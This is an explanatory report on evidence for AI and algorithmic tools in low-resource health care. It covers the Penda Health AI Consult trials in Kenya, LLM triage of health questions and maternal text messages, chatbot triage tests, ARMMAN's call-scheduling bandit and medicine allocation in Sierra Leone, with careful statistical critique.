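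Two doctors who read the same record often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Because the readers were blinded, this disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the groups rather than create one.

OpenAI, which had a stake in the result, funded the study, selected the doctors and took part in the analysis and writing. Of the 18 authors, ten were from Penda and seven from OpenAI. OpenAI also advised on the tool's development, according to its *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025). Random assignment and blinded readers make it harder for such interests to distort the error counts, but privacy rules prevent other researchers from checking the patient data.

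Penda also did more than introduce the software. From March, managers and respected colleagues coached clinicians on the tool and showed them how their use of it compared with their peers'. In February, before the coaching, treatment errors were only 4% lower in the AI group, a difference that chance could explain.

Clinicians spent a median of 16.4 minutes on a visit with the tool, compared with 13.0 minutes without it. For a clinician who sees 30 patients a day, that difference would add up to about an hour and 40 minutes.

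Penda phones patients eight days after a visit to ask how they are. In the AI group, 3.8% were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. A gap that small could easily be due to chance, and fewer than four in ten patients answered.

### The 2026 trial: no clear effect on patients

Agweyu and colleagues tested outcomes directly by randomising 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics, 52 to work with AI Consult and 51 without it. They analysed 9,347 patients who enrolled between April and July 2025. The trial was more independent than the earlier study because the Gates Foundation paid for it and OpenAI, which gave Penda computing credits and technical advice, had no role in the design or analysis. However, two authors held stock options in Penda.

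The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, a harmful prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and six Kenyan family physicians who didn't know which group each patient was in decided which events counted.

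In the table, an odds ratio below 1 means the event was less common with the tool, after adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers.

| Outcome | With AI Consult | Without | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Hospital stay or death | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |
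| Correct antibiotic decision in patients with fever | 61 of 145 (42%) | 79 of 170 (46%) | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.08) |

All four intervals include 1, so the trial did not establish a difference in any of these outcomes. The adjusted estimate for treatment failure is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

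The data are too weak to support the claim in Agweyu and colleagues' abstract that the tool is safe. Reviewers linked none of the 33 serious events to the tool, but the results are compatible with anything from a 70% reduction in the odds of hospital stays and deaths to almost a doubling. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that the trial could not rule out rare harms.

The records did improve. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds that the physicians rated the diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher with the tool, and the odds for the treatment plan 71% higher. The physicians did not know which officers had used AI, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

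These ratings are hard to reconcile with what officers did. Among patients with a fever, 76% received antibiotics with AI Consult and 79% without it. ePOCT+ cut antibiotic prescribing far more in Tanzania, though among a different mix of patients and with a blood test to support withholding the drugs. Officers with AI Consult also did not identify significantly more malnourished children. One possible explanation is that the physicians were partly grading the model's own text, since the record system lets officers copy its suggestions into their notes.

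Antibiotic costs fell by an adjusted US$0.15 per patient, while the model cost about US$0.04 per patient. At 400,000 visits a year, Penda would save roughly US$60,000 on antibiotics and pay about US$16,000 in model fees. Prescribing rates barely changed, so officers may have chosen cheaper drugs. Agweyu and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance, and it omits the costs of the record system, connecting it to the model and training staff.

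The median visit in the trial was equally long in both groups, so the tool may not always add the extra time seen in the 2025 study.

### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

The raw figures show slightly more treatment failures with AI Consult (an odds ratio of about 1.08), while the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 suggests fewer. Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal. A likely reason, inferred here from their table of patients by clinic, is that the two groups of patients were distributed differently across the clinics. The trial randomised officers, not patients, so at some clinics nearly everyone saw officers from the same group. At Kawangware, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and 24 saw one without it. The corresponding numbers were 90 and 585 at Pipeline, and 1,088 and 401 at Zimmerman, the busiest clinic.

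This can reverse a result. Suppose the tool prevents a fifth of failures at each of two clinics, and clinic B has sicker patients.

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 2 of 250 (0.8%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Clinic B | 32 of 1,000 (3.2%) | 10 of 250 (4.0%) |
| Both clinics | 34 of 1,250 (2.7%) | 20 of 1,250 (1.6%) |

The tool helps at both clinics, but the combined failure rate is much higher with it because most of the patients treated with it attended clinic B. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Adjusting for clinic largely removes the problem by comparing patients who attended the same one. If failures were more common at Zimmerman and Kawangware than at Pipeline, the raw figures from the trial would mislead in the same way. Differences between officers could add to the effect, because a few busy officers with many failures count for more in the raw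 rate than in the adjusted one.

The adjusted ratio is the better estimate, but it does not justify claiming that the tool prevents 23% of failures. Agweyu and colleagues note that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool. This is weaker support than it seems, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. The trial also lost track of 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the other. These are small shares of the patients, but each group had only about 100 failures, so a few more among the missing patients could shift the result.

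### Why better records did not bring measurably better health

The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues planned it to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. The comparison group's failure rate was 2.0%, as they had assumed, although they partly blame the imprecise result on a lower event rate than expected. They had assumed too large a benefit. If the true odds ratio is 0.77, the tool would lower failures from 2.0% to about 1.5%. Detecting that difference would take about 40,000 patients, by the standard formula with the trial's own allowance for differences between officers. For hospital stays and deaths, simulations commissioned by the team showed that more than 100,000 patients would be needed, and the team decided not to extend the trial.

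Most patients in primary care also get better whatever the clinician does. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, makes this point in the University of Birmingham account, and the 2025 study supports it. The doctors found treatment errors in about half of visits, yet only about 4% of the patients who answered the phone still felt unwell a week later. Most of the errors evidently did no harm that a patient would notice so soon. But a 14-day follow-up misses harm that comes later or affects other people. Untreated high blood pressure can lead to a stroke years afterwards, and needless antibiotics breed resistant bacteria.

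Patients' behaviour can even make poor care look better than good care. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients whom the doctors judged to have received an inappropriate medicine sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were reacting to whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. An officer who correctly withholds an antibiotic may therefore see more patients return, and the trial could count a return with unresolved symptoms as a treatment failure.

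Improvement was also hard to show at Penda because it already audited records and gave clinicians feedback, and its clinics had laboratories and pharmacies on site. The trial excluded patients who needed emergency stabilisation or immediate referral, for whom a missed danger sign matters most. Agweyu and colleagues expect larger gains where care is worse. That is plausible, but a rural public clinic may have no electronic records for the model to use and nobody to coach its staff.

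The two groups of officers may have been more alike than the design intended. They worked in the same clinics and could share what they learned. The trial began only four days after Penda's earlier rollout ended, so some officers in the comparison group had probably used AI Consult before. During that rollout, the share of visits in which the model's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, which suggests they were learning to avoid the mistakes it flagged. If they kept those habits, the trial would understate the tool's effect. Officers could also ignore the advice, and they followed it fully in only about a fifth of the red-alert consultations that the physicians reviewed.

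### Written cases and newer models

Researchers can find larger effects more easily with written cases, because each case has a known answer and the result doesn't depend on whether a patient recovers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians gave correct answers 70.8% of the time on their own and 82.6% of the time with an LLM. But when the LLM gave wrong advice and cited a source that seemed to support it, the physicians resisted the advice only 35% of the time, compared with 92% when there was no such source.

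Other trials are less favourable. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. It also describes one in which physicians with access to GPT-4 made better decisions about managing patients but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI assistance improved diagnosis, but physicians working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. All of these trials tested physicians. Clinical officers have less training, so they might gain more from good advice but also be less able to recognise bad advice.

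Both Penda studies used GPT-4o. OpenAI dates the version in the first study to August 2024. Agweyu and colleagues say they used the May 2025 release, although they began enrolling patients in April. Better models have since appeared, and researchers have begun to test some of them with clinicians. For example, *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) describes a Chinese randomised trial that recruited physicians in January 2026, though rare diseases differ greatly from the coughs and fevers seen in a Nairobi clinic.

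Penda can replace GPT-4o without rebuilding AI Consult, because the tool relies on written instructions rather than special training of the model. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, since advice is of little use once the officer has moved on, and a model that reasons at length could be too slow. It would also be hard to prove that a new model was better. Even if it prevented a third of treatment failures, a trial with the same design would need about 17,000 patients to detect the effect.

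## Can software triage people before they reach a clinic?

AI Consult advised clinical officers who had the patient in front of them. Many people need advice earlier, at home, when they or a community health worker must decide whether to travel to a clinic. When they ask software, often no clinician sees the exchange. LLMs write good answers to well-prepared questions from health workers, and software can help nurses find the urgent messages among thousands of texts from pregnant women. Trials have not yet shown that either improves patients' health, and chatbots do much worse when ordinary people supply the facts themselves.

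### Questions from community health workers

In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) asked 101 community health workers in four Rwandan districts to record questions about typical patients. The workers spoke in Kinyarwanda, and linguists corrected the software's transcripts and translations. Nurses accepted 5,609 of the 7,143 questions submitted. Five LLMs answered nearly all of these, and 14 general practitioners and six senior nurses answered the same questions, dividing them among themselves.

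Senior Rwandan doctors then rated the answers to 506 questions from 1 to 5 on 11 scales, including accuracy, omissions, possible harm and fit with local conditions. The best models, Gemini-2 and GPT-4o, averaged 4.49 and 4.48, and Gemini-2 beat the general practitioners by an average of 0.83 points. The practitioners did fairly well at avoiding irrelevant content (4.02) but worse at including everything important (3.38). Rutunda and colleagues note that the raters seemed to prefer the models' longer, more structured answers. Health workers on home visits might prefer shorter answers.

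When the researchers asked the models 105 of the questions in Kinyarwanda, four models' scores fell by an average of 0.15 points but still beat the clinicians' scores. The fifth model, Meditron-70B, produced unusable text. Scores could fall further in a live voice service, because no linguist would correct the transcript before it reached the model.

An answer from a model cost about US$0.0035 in English and US$0.0044 in Kinyarwanda, compared with US$3.80 from a nurse and US$5.43 from a general practitioner. Rutunda and colleagues describe the models as over 500 times cheaper, though by their averages the ratio is at least 860. But the clinicians' fees were probably above normal pay, and the models' costs leave out supervision. If each of Rwanda's 60,000 community health workers asked one question every working day, the answers would cost roughly US$65,000 a year at the Kinyarwanda price.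 Having doctors check them would cost over US$13 million, even at a tenth of the study's fee for raters.

These ratings show that the models can write good advice, but not whether a health worker would follow it, whether the family could reach the clinic it recommends, or whether the patient would recover. At Penda, reviewers also rated decisions more highly when officers had an LLM, but there was no clear effect on patients. The Rwandan questions were also unusually complete, because the researchers had trained the workers to give their own assessment along with the patient's age, symptoms and history, and the nurses rejected questions that lacked the information a clinician would need. In all, 21% of questions were rejected, including some for poor audio, and a model might have done worst on some of these.

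*Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries* (Moosa, Malumi and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller study in Lagos, in which 36 doctors, nurses and community health workers answered 15 questions with and without ChatGPT-3.5, an already old model. Clinicians preferred the answers written with ChatGPT's help, without knowing which those were, and non-physicians gained the most from using it. The community health workers were also less likely than the doctors and nurses to disagree with ChatGPT. This is a concern if the workers who gain most from advice are also the least likely to reject it when it is wrong. The study has not been peer reviewed and involved no patients.

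### Sorting pregnant women's texts

PROMPTS, a free text-message service run by the Kenyan non-profit Jacaranda Health, combines automated replies with a human help desk. Women typically join at an antenatal visit and receive advice and appointment reminders in English or Swahili. They can also text a question at any time. Vatsa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women*, describe how the service handles it:

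1. Language software labels the text with what the woman is asking about and how urgent it seems.
2. If the text seems routine, as about 86% did, the software sends guidance automatically.
3. If not, the text goes to trained staff, who work around the clock and answer high-priority cases within a minute.

In Citizen Digital's *PROMPTS*, a Jacaranda representative said that the AI still drafts a reply to an urgent text, but the help desk decides whether to send a response or phone the woman and refer her to hospital. Staff call again two days after treatment. A second AI tool scores the automated replies, and the service sends only those that score above 90%.

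The service sorts the texts because of its workload. It receives 10,000 to 12,000 questions a day and passes about 30% of them to around a dozen nurses, according to the Rockefeller Foundation, one of its funders. That would be 250 to 300 questions per nurse per day, so every false alarm takes time from a very small team. A missed emergency is worse, because the woman gets an automated reply and a nurse may never read her text.

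The published accounts of PROMPTS contain little information on how often this happens. AI4D's *Revolutionizing Maternal Healthcare with AI* claims that 90% of the high-risk cases PROMPTS flags receive timely hospital care. Even if correct, that figure excludes the women whose texts the software failed to flag.

A similar service in India has measured its errors. Noora Health's nurses answer more than 50,000 medical questions a month on WhatsApp, and software flags the likely emergencies for them. Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India*, compared several designs on 427 real messages, 147 of which clinicians had labelled as emergencies. All used the same LLM, Gemini-2.5-Flash, and the published rates work out to these counts:

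| Design | Emergencies flagged | Emergencies missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM decides, using a list of danger signs | 83 | 64 | 44 |
| LLM decides, using clinicians' detailed rules | 123 | 24 | 87 |
| LLM extracts symptoms, and a separate program applies the rules | 119 | 28 | 73 |

Most of the improvement came from writing down rules that clinicians already used, such as treating a baby's reduced movement as an emergency in the second or third trimester but not in the first. Noora Health chose the last design because its clinicians can trace an error to its source and correct a rule themselves. In one case, a pregnant woman reported a blood pressure of 167 and the LLM extracted the symptom correctly, but the rule covered only women enrolled as high-risk, and she was not.

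The new system went live in June 2026 and has flagged 18.7% of 152,421 messages. Nurses marked 17.8% of those flags as false alarms, compared with 38% in the test. That share would be expected to rise in live use, where emergencies seem to be rarer than in the test set. The test may have contained harder messages, or busy nurses may not report every false alarm. The claim that missed emergencies have not increased depends on the same nurses' reports. Nurses may also misjudge messages, since even the clinicians who labelled the test messages without time pressure agreed on only 83% of them.

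Vatsa and colleagues tested PROMPTS in a trial that enrolled 6,139 women at 40 Kenyan health facilities in late 2021. Half of the facilities offered the service. At those facilities, 48% of women had the recommended number of postnatal visits, compared with 41% at the others. But PROMPTS had no significant effect on a combined measure of care-seeking for danger signs. For example, 56% of women at the PROMPTS facilities had sought care for a danger sign in pregnancy, compared with 54% elsewhere. The women reported these outcomes by phone, and the trial was too small to detect effects on health. The trial also tested the whole service, including the reminders, so it cannot show what the sorting contributed.

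### Local languages and alphabets

Many Indians type their own language in the Roman alphabet, as in "bachcha move nahi kar raha", which mixes Hindi and English to say that the baby isn't moving. Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) report in *Script Gap* that 83% of the Hindi and 73% of the Telugu in messages to one Indian maternal health organisation was in Roman script. They asked several LLMs to label real messages as emergencies, non-emergencies or too vague to judge. A combined accuracy score fell by up to 24 points when the messages were in Roman script instead of the language's own script.

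The effect on safety was smaller than that figure suggests. The four best models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, correctly labelled an average of 67% of emergencies in native script and 65% in Roman script. The share of non-emergencies they labelled too vague changed more, rising from 13% to 25%. At a service like PROMPTS, this would add to the nurses' queue more than it would hide emergencies. But the models missed about a third of emergencies in both scripts, so language is only part of the problem.

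Using GPT-4o to rewrite Roman-script messages in their native script before giving them to the model Qwen3-80B raised its score from 70.5% to 78.0%, almost the same as for messages originally in native script. Noora Health translates every message into English before the LLM looks for symptoms. Its software caught between 73% and 87% of emergencies depending on the language, but each language had only 11 to 45 emergencies, so the differences could be due to chance.

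### When the public consults a chatbot

No nurse checks the answers a general chatbot gives. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, nearly one in five of which were about someone's own symptoms or condition. Such questions were more common in the evening and at night, when clinics are closed.

People using an LLM may fail to identify a condition that the model identifies when tested alone. The clearest evidence comes from a randomised study by Bean and colleagues, described in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026). LLMs working alone identified the correct condition in 94.9% of written scenarios. When 1,298 members of the public took part, those using the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5% of cases. Naming a condition is not triage, since a person can go to hospital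 without knowing what is wrong, but the large gap shows that a model's score alone is a poor predictor of how well people will do when they use it.

Ramaswamy and colleagues gave ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool, 60 cases written by clinicians, varied the details, and collected 960 responses (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies and over-triaged 65% of non-urgent cases, judged against ratings by three physicians, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians (*Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*). It recognised classic emergencies such as stroke, but its advice in borderline cases often became less urgent when friends or relatives in the case played down the symptoms.

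Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, dispute the 52% figure. The test behind that figure required the tool to choose one of four letters and did not let it ask questions. The researchers gave five leading models an asthma emergency, both with and without the requirement to choose a letter. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 trials when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer freely. Two Gemini models showed the same pattern, but two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

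This is good evidence that 52% is not a reliable estimate of what happens in ordinary use, but weaker evidence that chatbots are safe. Across the 17 scenarios, the models' advice matched the correct level of urgency only 70% of the time, even when messages were written naturally and the models could answer freely. The researchers did not have access to ChatGPT Health, and they used two of the five tested models to grade the free answers. When they ran the original study's exact prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 rated a dangerous complication of diabetes as an emergency in only 9 of 16 versions.

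None of these chatbot tests took place where clinicians are scarce, and their error rates probably won't apply in Kenya or Rwanda, where diseases, languages and distances to care differ. Getting the facts from a worried person will probably be difficult there too, and may be harder by text message, since a standard SMS holds only 160 characters.

### The symptom nobody mentions

Suppose a man texts a chatbot that he has been vomiting since last night and thinks it's food poisoning. The chatbot asks what he ate, and he says chicken from a roadside stall. It replies that this fits food poisoning and should pass in a day or two, and suggests sips of water and plain food, so he goes to bed. He hasn't mentioned that he injects insulin for diabetes and skipped his last dose because he wasn't eating. He may have diabetic ketoacidosis, in which acids build up in the blood, and he could die without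 hospital treatment.

Asking "Do you have any long-term illness, or take any regular medicine, including injections?" would bring this out. If he mentions insulin, the chatbot should ask whether he has missed a dose and whether his breathing is normal. The question avoids the word "diabetes" because someone who calls the illness "sugar" may not respond to that word. A person with undiagnosed diabetes would truthfully answer no, so the chatbot should also ask about unusual thirst.

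As an invented example, suppose that 10,000 people report vomiting. Of these, 20 have ketoacidosis and 200 take insulin, including 18 of the 20 people with ketoacidosis. Learning that someone in this group takes insulin raises their estimated chance of ketoacidosis from 0.2% to 9%.

| | People | With ketoacidosis | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the question | 10,000 | 20 | 0.2% |
| Takes insulin | 200 | 18 | 9% |
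| Does not take insulin | 9,800 | 2 | 0.02% |

With the earlier example's 5% threshold for urgent care, home care is the sensible advice for all 10,000 people before they are asked whether they take insulin. Once they have answered, the 200 who take insulin need urgent care, even though the model's medical knowledge hasn't changed.

A written test case hides this problem because whoever wrote it has already chosen the facts that matter. If the case doesn't mention diabetes, the patient probably doesn't have it, whereas a sick person sending a text may not mention their diabetes simply because they didn't think it was relevant.

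In July 2026, Hua and colleagues tested a case much like this one on three models that approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In one set of runs, a simulated patient revealed medical facts only when asked. The models uncovered the diabetes in only one of six runs before the script disclosed the missed insulin. After that disclosure, every model gave more urgent advice. In a second case, about a sore calf that might have been a blood clot, the models uncovered the patient's recent long car journey in all six runs. The models evidently ask some useful questions, but they don't reliably ask the most important one. The test was small, with one run per model and condition, and had no human clinician for comparison.

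A short instruction to ask questions first reduced the number of first replies that gave home-care advice before the patient had answered anything from 9 of 12 to none across four cases. That helps people who stop reading after the first paragraph, but the instruction did not make the models ask about diabetes. Diabetes came up in only one run, which did not include the instruction.

Fixed lists of questions are a more dependable remedy. *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) describes a chatbot that follows 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association, so the chart rather than the LLM determines what to ask. The chatbot took the correct path through the charts 99% of the time, although only in simulated conversations. Noora Health's nurses ask for missing details, but its software does not yet. Noora Health is planning a randomised trial of the whole WhatsApp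 service, which could show whether combining software and nurses improves patients' health.

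## How do algorithms share out scarce staff time, medicines and beds?

A triage tool orders a queue, and most patients at the back still see someone eventually. When a health service has a fixed number of phone calls, medicines or beds, some people get nothing. Software that shares them out has to estimate how much the help would benefit each person, as well as who is in danger, and somebody has to decide what counts as a benefit.

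### Risk and benefit

Suppose that three patients need the only free bed in an intensive-care unit, and that their doctors somehow know the exact chances of survival.

| Patient | Survival without the bed | Survival with the bed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 15% | 10 points |
| B | 40% | 80% | 40 points |
| C | 70% | 90% | 20 points |

A is in the most danger and C has the best prospects, but B gains the most from the bed. On average, 1.55 of the three patients survive if B gets it, compared with 1.35 if C does and 1.25 if A does. Even a model that perfectly predicted each patient's risk of dying without a bed would rank A first.

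Risk models such as Smart Triage estimate only how likely a patient is to have a bad outcome. The benefit of giving that patient a bed is harder to estimate because each patient either gets one or doesn't, so no record contains both outcomes. Researchers have to compare similar people who did and did not get help, ideally when help was assigned at random.

### Choosing which mothers to call

The Indian non-profit ARMMAN sends automated voice messages about health to women during pregnancy and for a year after birth. Many stop listening. A call from a health worker may bring them back, but staff can call only a small share of them each week. *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) describes how ARMMAN and Google built software to choose whom to call. Their first model predicted which women would drop out, but they replaced it because such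 a model can flag more women than staff can reach and doesn't help staff choose among them each week.

The replacement treats the choice as a restless bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler who faces a row of slot machines, or one-armed bandits, and can pull only a few arms at a time. The machines are "restless" because they change whether or not the gambler pulls them. Here each woman is a machine and each call is a pull. The method has four steps:

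1. The software puts each woman in one of two states. She is "engaging" if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds that week, and "not engaging" otherwise.
2. For each state, it estimates the probability that she will be engaging next week if a health worker calls her, and the probability if nobody does.
3. It uses these probabilities to compute her Whittle index. Imagine that ARMMAN earned a bonus, measured in weeks of listening, for leaving her alone. The index is the smallest bonus that would make leaving her alone as good as calling her.
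4. Staff call the women with the highest indices until the week's calls run out. The software then updates every woman's state.

For a woman who is not listening, the index has a simple form, provided that calls help non-listeners at least as much as listeners:

index = β(q − p) / (1 − β(r − p))

p is the chance that a woman who has stopped listening resumes next week without a call, q is her chance with a call, and r is the chance that a woman who is listening continues without one. The discount factor β makes later weeks count for less. The example below compares two invented women, with β set at 0.9.

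| | p | q | r | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First woman | 60% | 85% | 70% | 0.25 |
| Second woman | 5% | 25% | 90% | 0.77 |

A call raises the first woman's chance of listening next week by 25 percentage points and the second woman's by only 20, so someone planning one week ahead would call the first. But the first woman would probably start listening again soon without a call. The second would stay away for 20 weeks on average, and once back she tends to keep listening. In simulations with both kinds of women, Mate and colleagues found that planning one week ahead could do worse than calling women at random. Ranking by the index is an approximation, used because finding the best schedule for thousands of women would take far too much computation.

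The hardest part is estimating the probabilities, since ARMMAN has only a few weeks of data on most women and has never called many of them. Mate and colleagues sorted 4,238 earlier participants into 40 clusters with similar listening patterns and pooled the records within each cluster. A second model then assigned each new woman to a cluster from details such as her age, education and income, and who in the family owned the phone. With 40 clusters and two states, ARMMAN needed only 80 index values, which it could store in a table. The whole method depends on the effect of a call, but that is the quantity with the least data. A few clusters had no usable data on calls, so the researchers had to fill in the missing probabilities.

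### What the calls achieved

The field study randomly divided 23,003 women into three equal groups and ran for seven weeks from April 2021. All the women kept receiving the automated messages. Staff also called an average of 225 women a week in each of two groups, following the bandit's ranking in one and the order of enrolment in the other. They made no extra calls to the third group. Compared with the number of women listening at the start, that group lost a total of 1,944 weeks of listening.

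| Comparison | Reduction in lost weeks of listening | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit against no extra calls | 32% (622 weeks) | 0.044 |
| Enrolment order against no extra calls | 5% (101 weeks) | 0.74 |
| Bandit against enrolment order | 28% | 0.098 |

The bandit's calls saved about 0.4 weeks of listening per call during the study. Mate and colleagues describe its advantage over enrolment order as significant, but the p-value was 0.098, above the usual 0.05 threshold. Calling non-listeners at random might also have produced some of the advantage. In the first week, all of the bandit's calls went to women who were not listening, compared with 64% of the calls made in enrolment order. A fourth group, called at random from the non-listeners, would have shown what the probabilities added.

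ARMMAN and Google ran follow-up studies of the system in January and May 2022, each time training it on data from the previous study, according to *Decision-Focused Evaluation* (2023). A later version uses decision-focused learning, which trains the model to make better choices about whom to call rather than to predict probabilities as accurately as possible. The system had served 350,000 mothers by 2024, according to *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025).

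Dasgupta and colleagues also tested whether the calls improved health behaviour. They randomly divided 34,453 women who registered in late 2023 into two groups. The software picked 4,495 women from each group, but health workers called only those in the first. Interviewers who did not know which group each woman was in later surveyed 701 women who had answered the call and 850 from the other group. All of them had given birth after the calling period began. In the first two of three monthly cohorts, 31% of the women who had answered were using calcium pills after the birth, compared with 24% of the others (p = 0.041). For iron pills, the figures were 28% and 23% (p = 0.098). In the third cohort, whose members already listened more, the researchers found no significant difference.

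This is weak evidence of a benefit. With 22 questions, about one result would be expected to reach p < 0.05 by chance, and two did. The second was about the baby's birth weight. Dasgupta and colleagues interpret it as a sign that mothers knew more, but they scored an answer as correct if the baby weighed 2.5 kg or more, and 99% of mothers in both groups knew the weight. The result therefore reflects how much the babies weighed, and a single phone call is unlikely to have raised the share at or above 2.5 kg from 77% to 84%. The two groups may have already been different. Everyone in the first group had answered a health worker's call before the survey, but the researchers couldn't check whether women in the second would have answered one. The researchers matched women by their Whittle index, but that doesn't necessarily remove this difference.

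The evidence on fairness is also limited. *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) used education and income to test for unfairness because ARMMAN does not collect data on caste or religion. Not collecting these data protects women's privacy but prevents a direct check on whether women from lower castes get fewer calls. The bandit also concentrates help. In the first week of the 2021 study, its calls went to women in only four clusters, while calls made in enrolment order reached 20. A woman who rarely responds to calls, perhaps because her husband keeps the phone, could rank too low to be called week after week.

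### Distributing medicines in Sierra Leone

Since 2010, Sierra Leone's policy has been to provide free medicines to pregnant women and children under five. The National Medical Supplies Agency distributes these medicines, supplied mostly by donors, to health facilities every three months. Officials estimated that about 42% of facilities' requests went unfilled (Chung, Bayoh and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning*). Shortages occurred even when the country had enough stock, because some facilities received more than they could use. The agency used a spreadsheet to forecast demand from average use over the previous three months, so its forecasts missed seasonal changes such as the rise in malaria.

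Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania worked with the agency on a replacement. They had at most 37 monthly records for each product at each facility, and many were unreliable. They discarded records that contained only zeros or whose stock figures did not add up. They also excluded from training the months when a facility ran out of a product, because the amount it handed out then understates what patients needed. As a result, the facilities with the worst shortages had the least training data.

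To compensate for the patchy data, the researchers trained one model on all medicines and facilities together, and another on supplies such as syringes. If well-documented clinics need more malaria drugs in the rainy season, the model can apply that pattern to similar clinics with few records. The researchers also used satellite images, travel times and census data to estimate how many women and children each facility serves. From these estimates they created artificial records, which pull the forecasts for poorly documented facilities towards the expected needs of their population. Finally, they gave more weight in training to facilities that were likely to run short, where a forecasting error does the most harm.

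A second program then divides the national stock of each product. If facility n has a stock of sₙ and an uncertain demand of Dₙ, the program chooses the amount aₙ to send it by solving:

minimise the sum over all facilities of E[max(Dₙ − sₙ − aₙ, 0)], with the total of all aₙ no larger than the national stock

The bracketed term is the unmet demand at one facility, and E is its average over the range of possible demand. In effect, each pack goes to the facility most likely to need one more. A clinic with an 80% chance of using another pack gets it before a clinic with a 30% chance. Once all the packs are allocated, the facilities that received any have roughly equal chances of running short.

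In tests on stored data, the new system left 98% less unmet demand than the spreadsheet. It left only 27% less than simply allocating by population, which suggests that the agency could have achieved much of the improvement without machine learning. The field evaluation did not test that simpler option.

The government introduced the system in five of the 16 districts, chosen at random, in the second quarter of 2023 and extended it nationwide in the third. Planners could change the system's amounts but mostly followed them. To measure the effect, Chung and colleagues weighted the facilities in the other 11 districts so that their past trend matched the trend in the five, then compared how medicine use changed. They estimated that the system raised use of the allocated products by 19%, and most of their alternative analyses gave increases of between 15% and 30%. For the main result, the paper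 reports p < 0.01 in the text but p < 0.05 in the table, and the published standard error implies about 0.012.

With only five districts, a local event in one of them could affect the result. The agency also set aside supplies for the other districts first and gave the five whatever remained. A large remainder would have raised use there regardless of how well the software divided it. Another analysis, which included the nationwide phase, is somewhat reassuring on this point. It compared products allocated by the software with products the agency distributed by existing methods, and found an 18% increase in use.

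| Outcome | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Use at hospitals and larger health centres | +36% |
| Use at small health posts | +10%, not significant |
| Use at facilities that had run out of a product before | +32% |
| Stockouts | −4.6%, not significant |

Chung and colleagues estimated the system's health benefits rather than measuring them. They put its cost at US$5.24 per year of healthy life gained, which is very low, but their inputs imply a gain of only about 69 healthy years annually for the whole country. The true gain could be larger, because they made cautious assumptions about what each medicine achieves. However, the only cost they count is a server fee of US$30 a month, which leaves out developing the system. Software also can't distribute medicines that a country doesn't have, and in the fourth quarter of 2023 the government made no allocation because donors had sent too little.

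### Rationing intensive-care beds by score

In 2010, public hospitals in low- and middle-income countries had less than a tenth of the critical-care beds found in rich countries, relative to population and hospital size. *Causes and Outcomes of Intensive Care Admission Refusals*, an audit from a rural hospital in South Africa's Eastern Cape, cites this estimate. With so few beds, doctors there were turning patients away long before COVID-19.

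When the COVID-19 pandemic arrived, the Critical Care Society of Southern Africa published rules for rationing intensive care beds. It hurriedly adapted them from University of Pittsburgh guidelines, according to *Prioritising ‘already-scarce’ intensive care unit resources in the midst of COVID-19*. Under the South African rules, a triage team led by an acute care physician decides who gets a bed and later reassesses whether to continue treatment. The Pittsburgh model gives patients points for failing organs, which predict death in hospital, and for other illnesses likely to shorten their lives afterwards. Patients with fewer points have priority.

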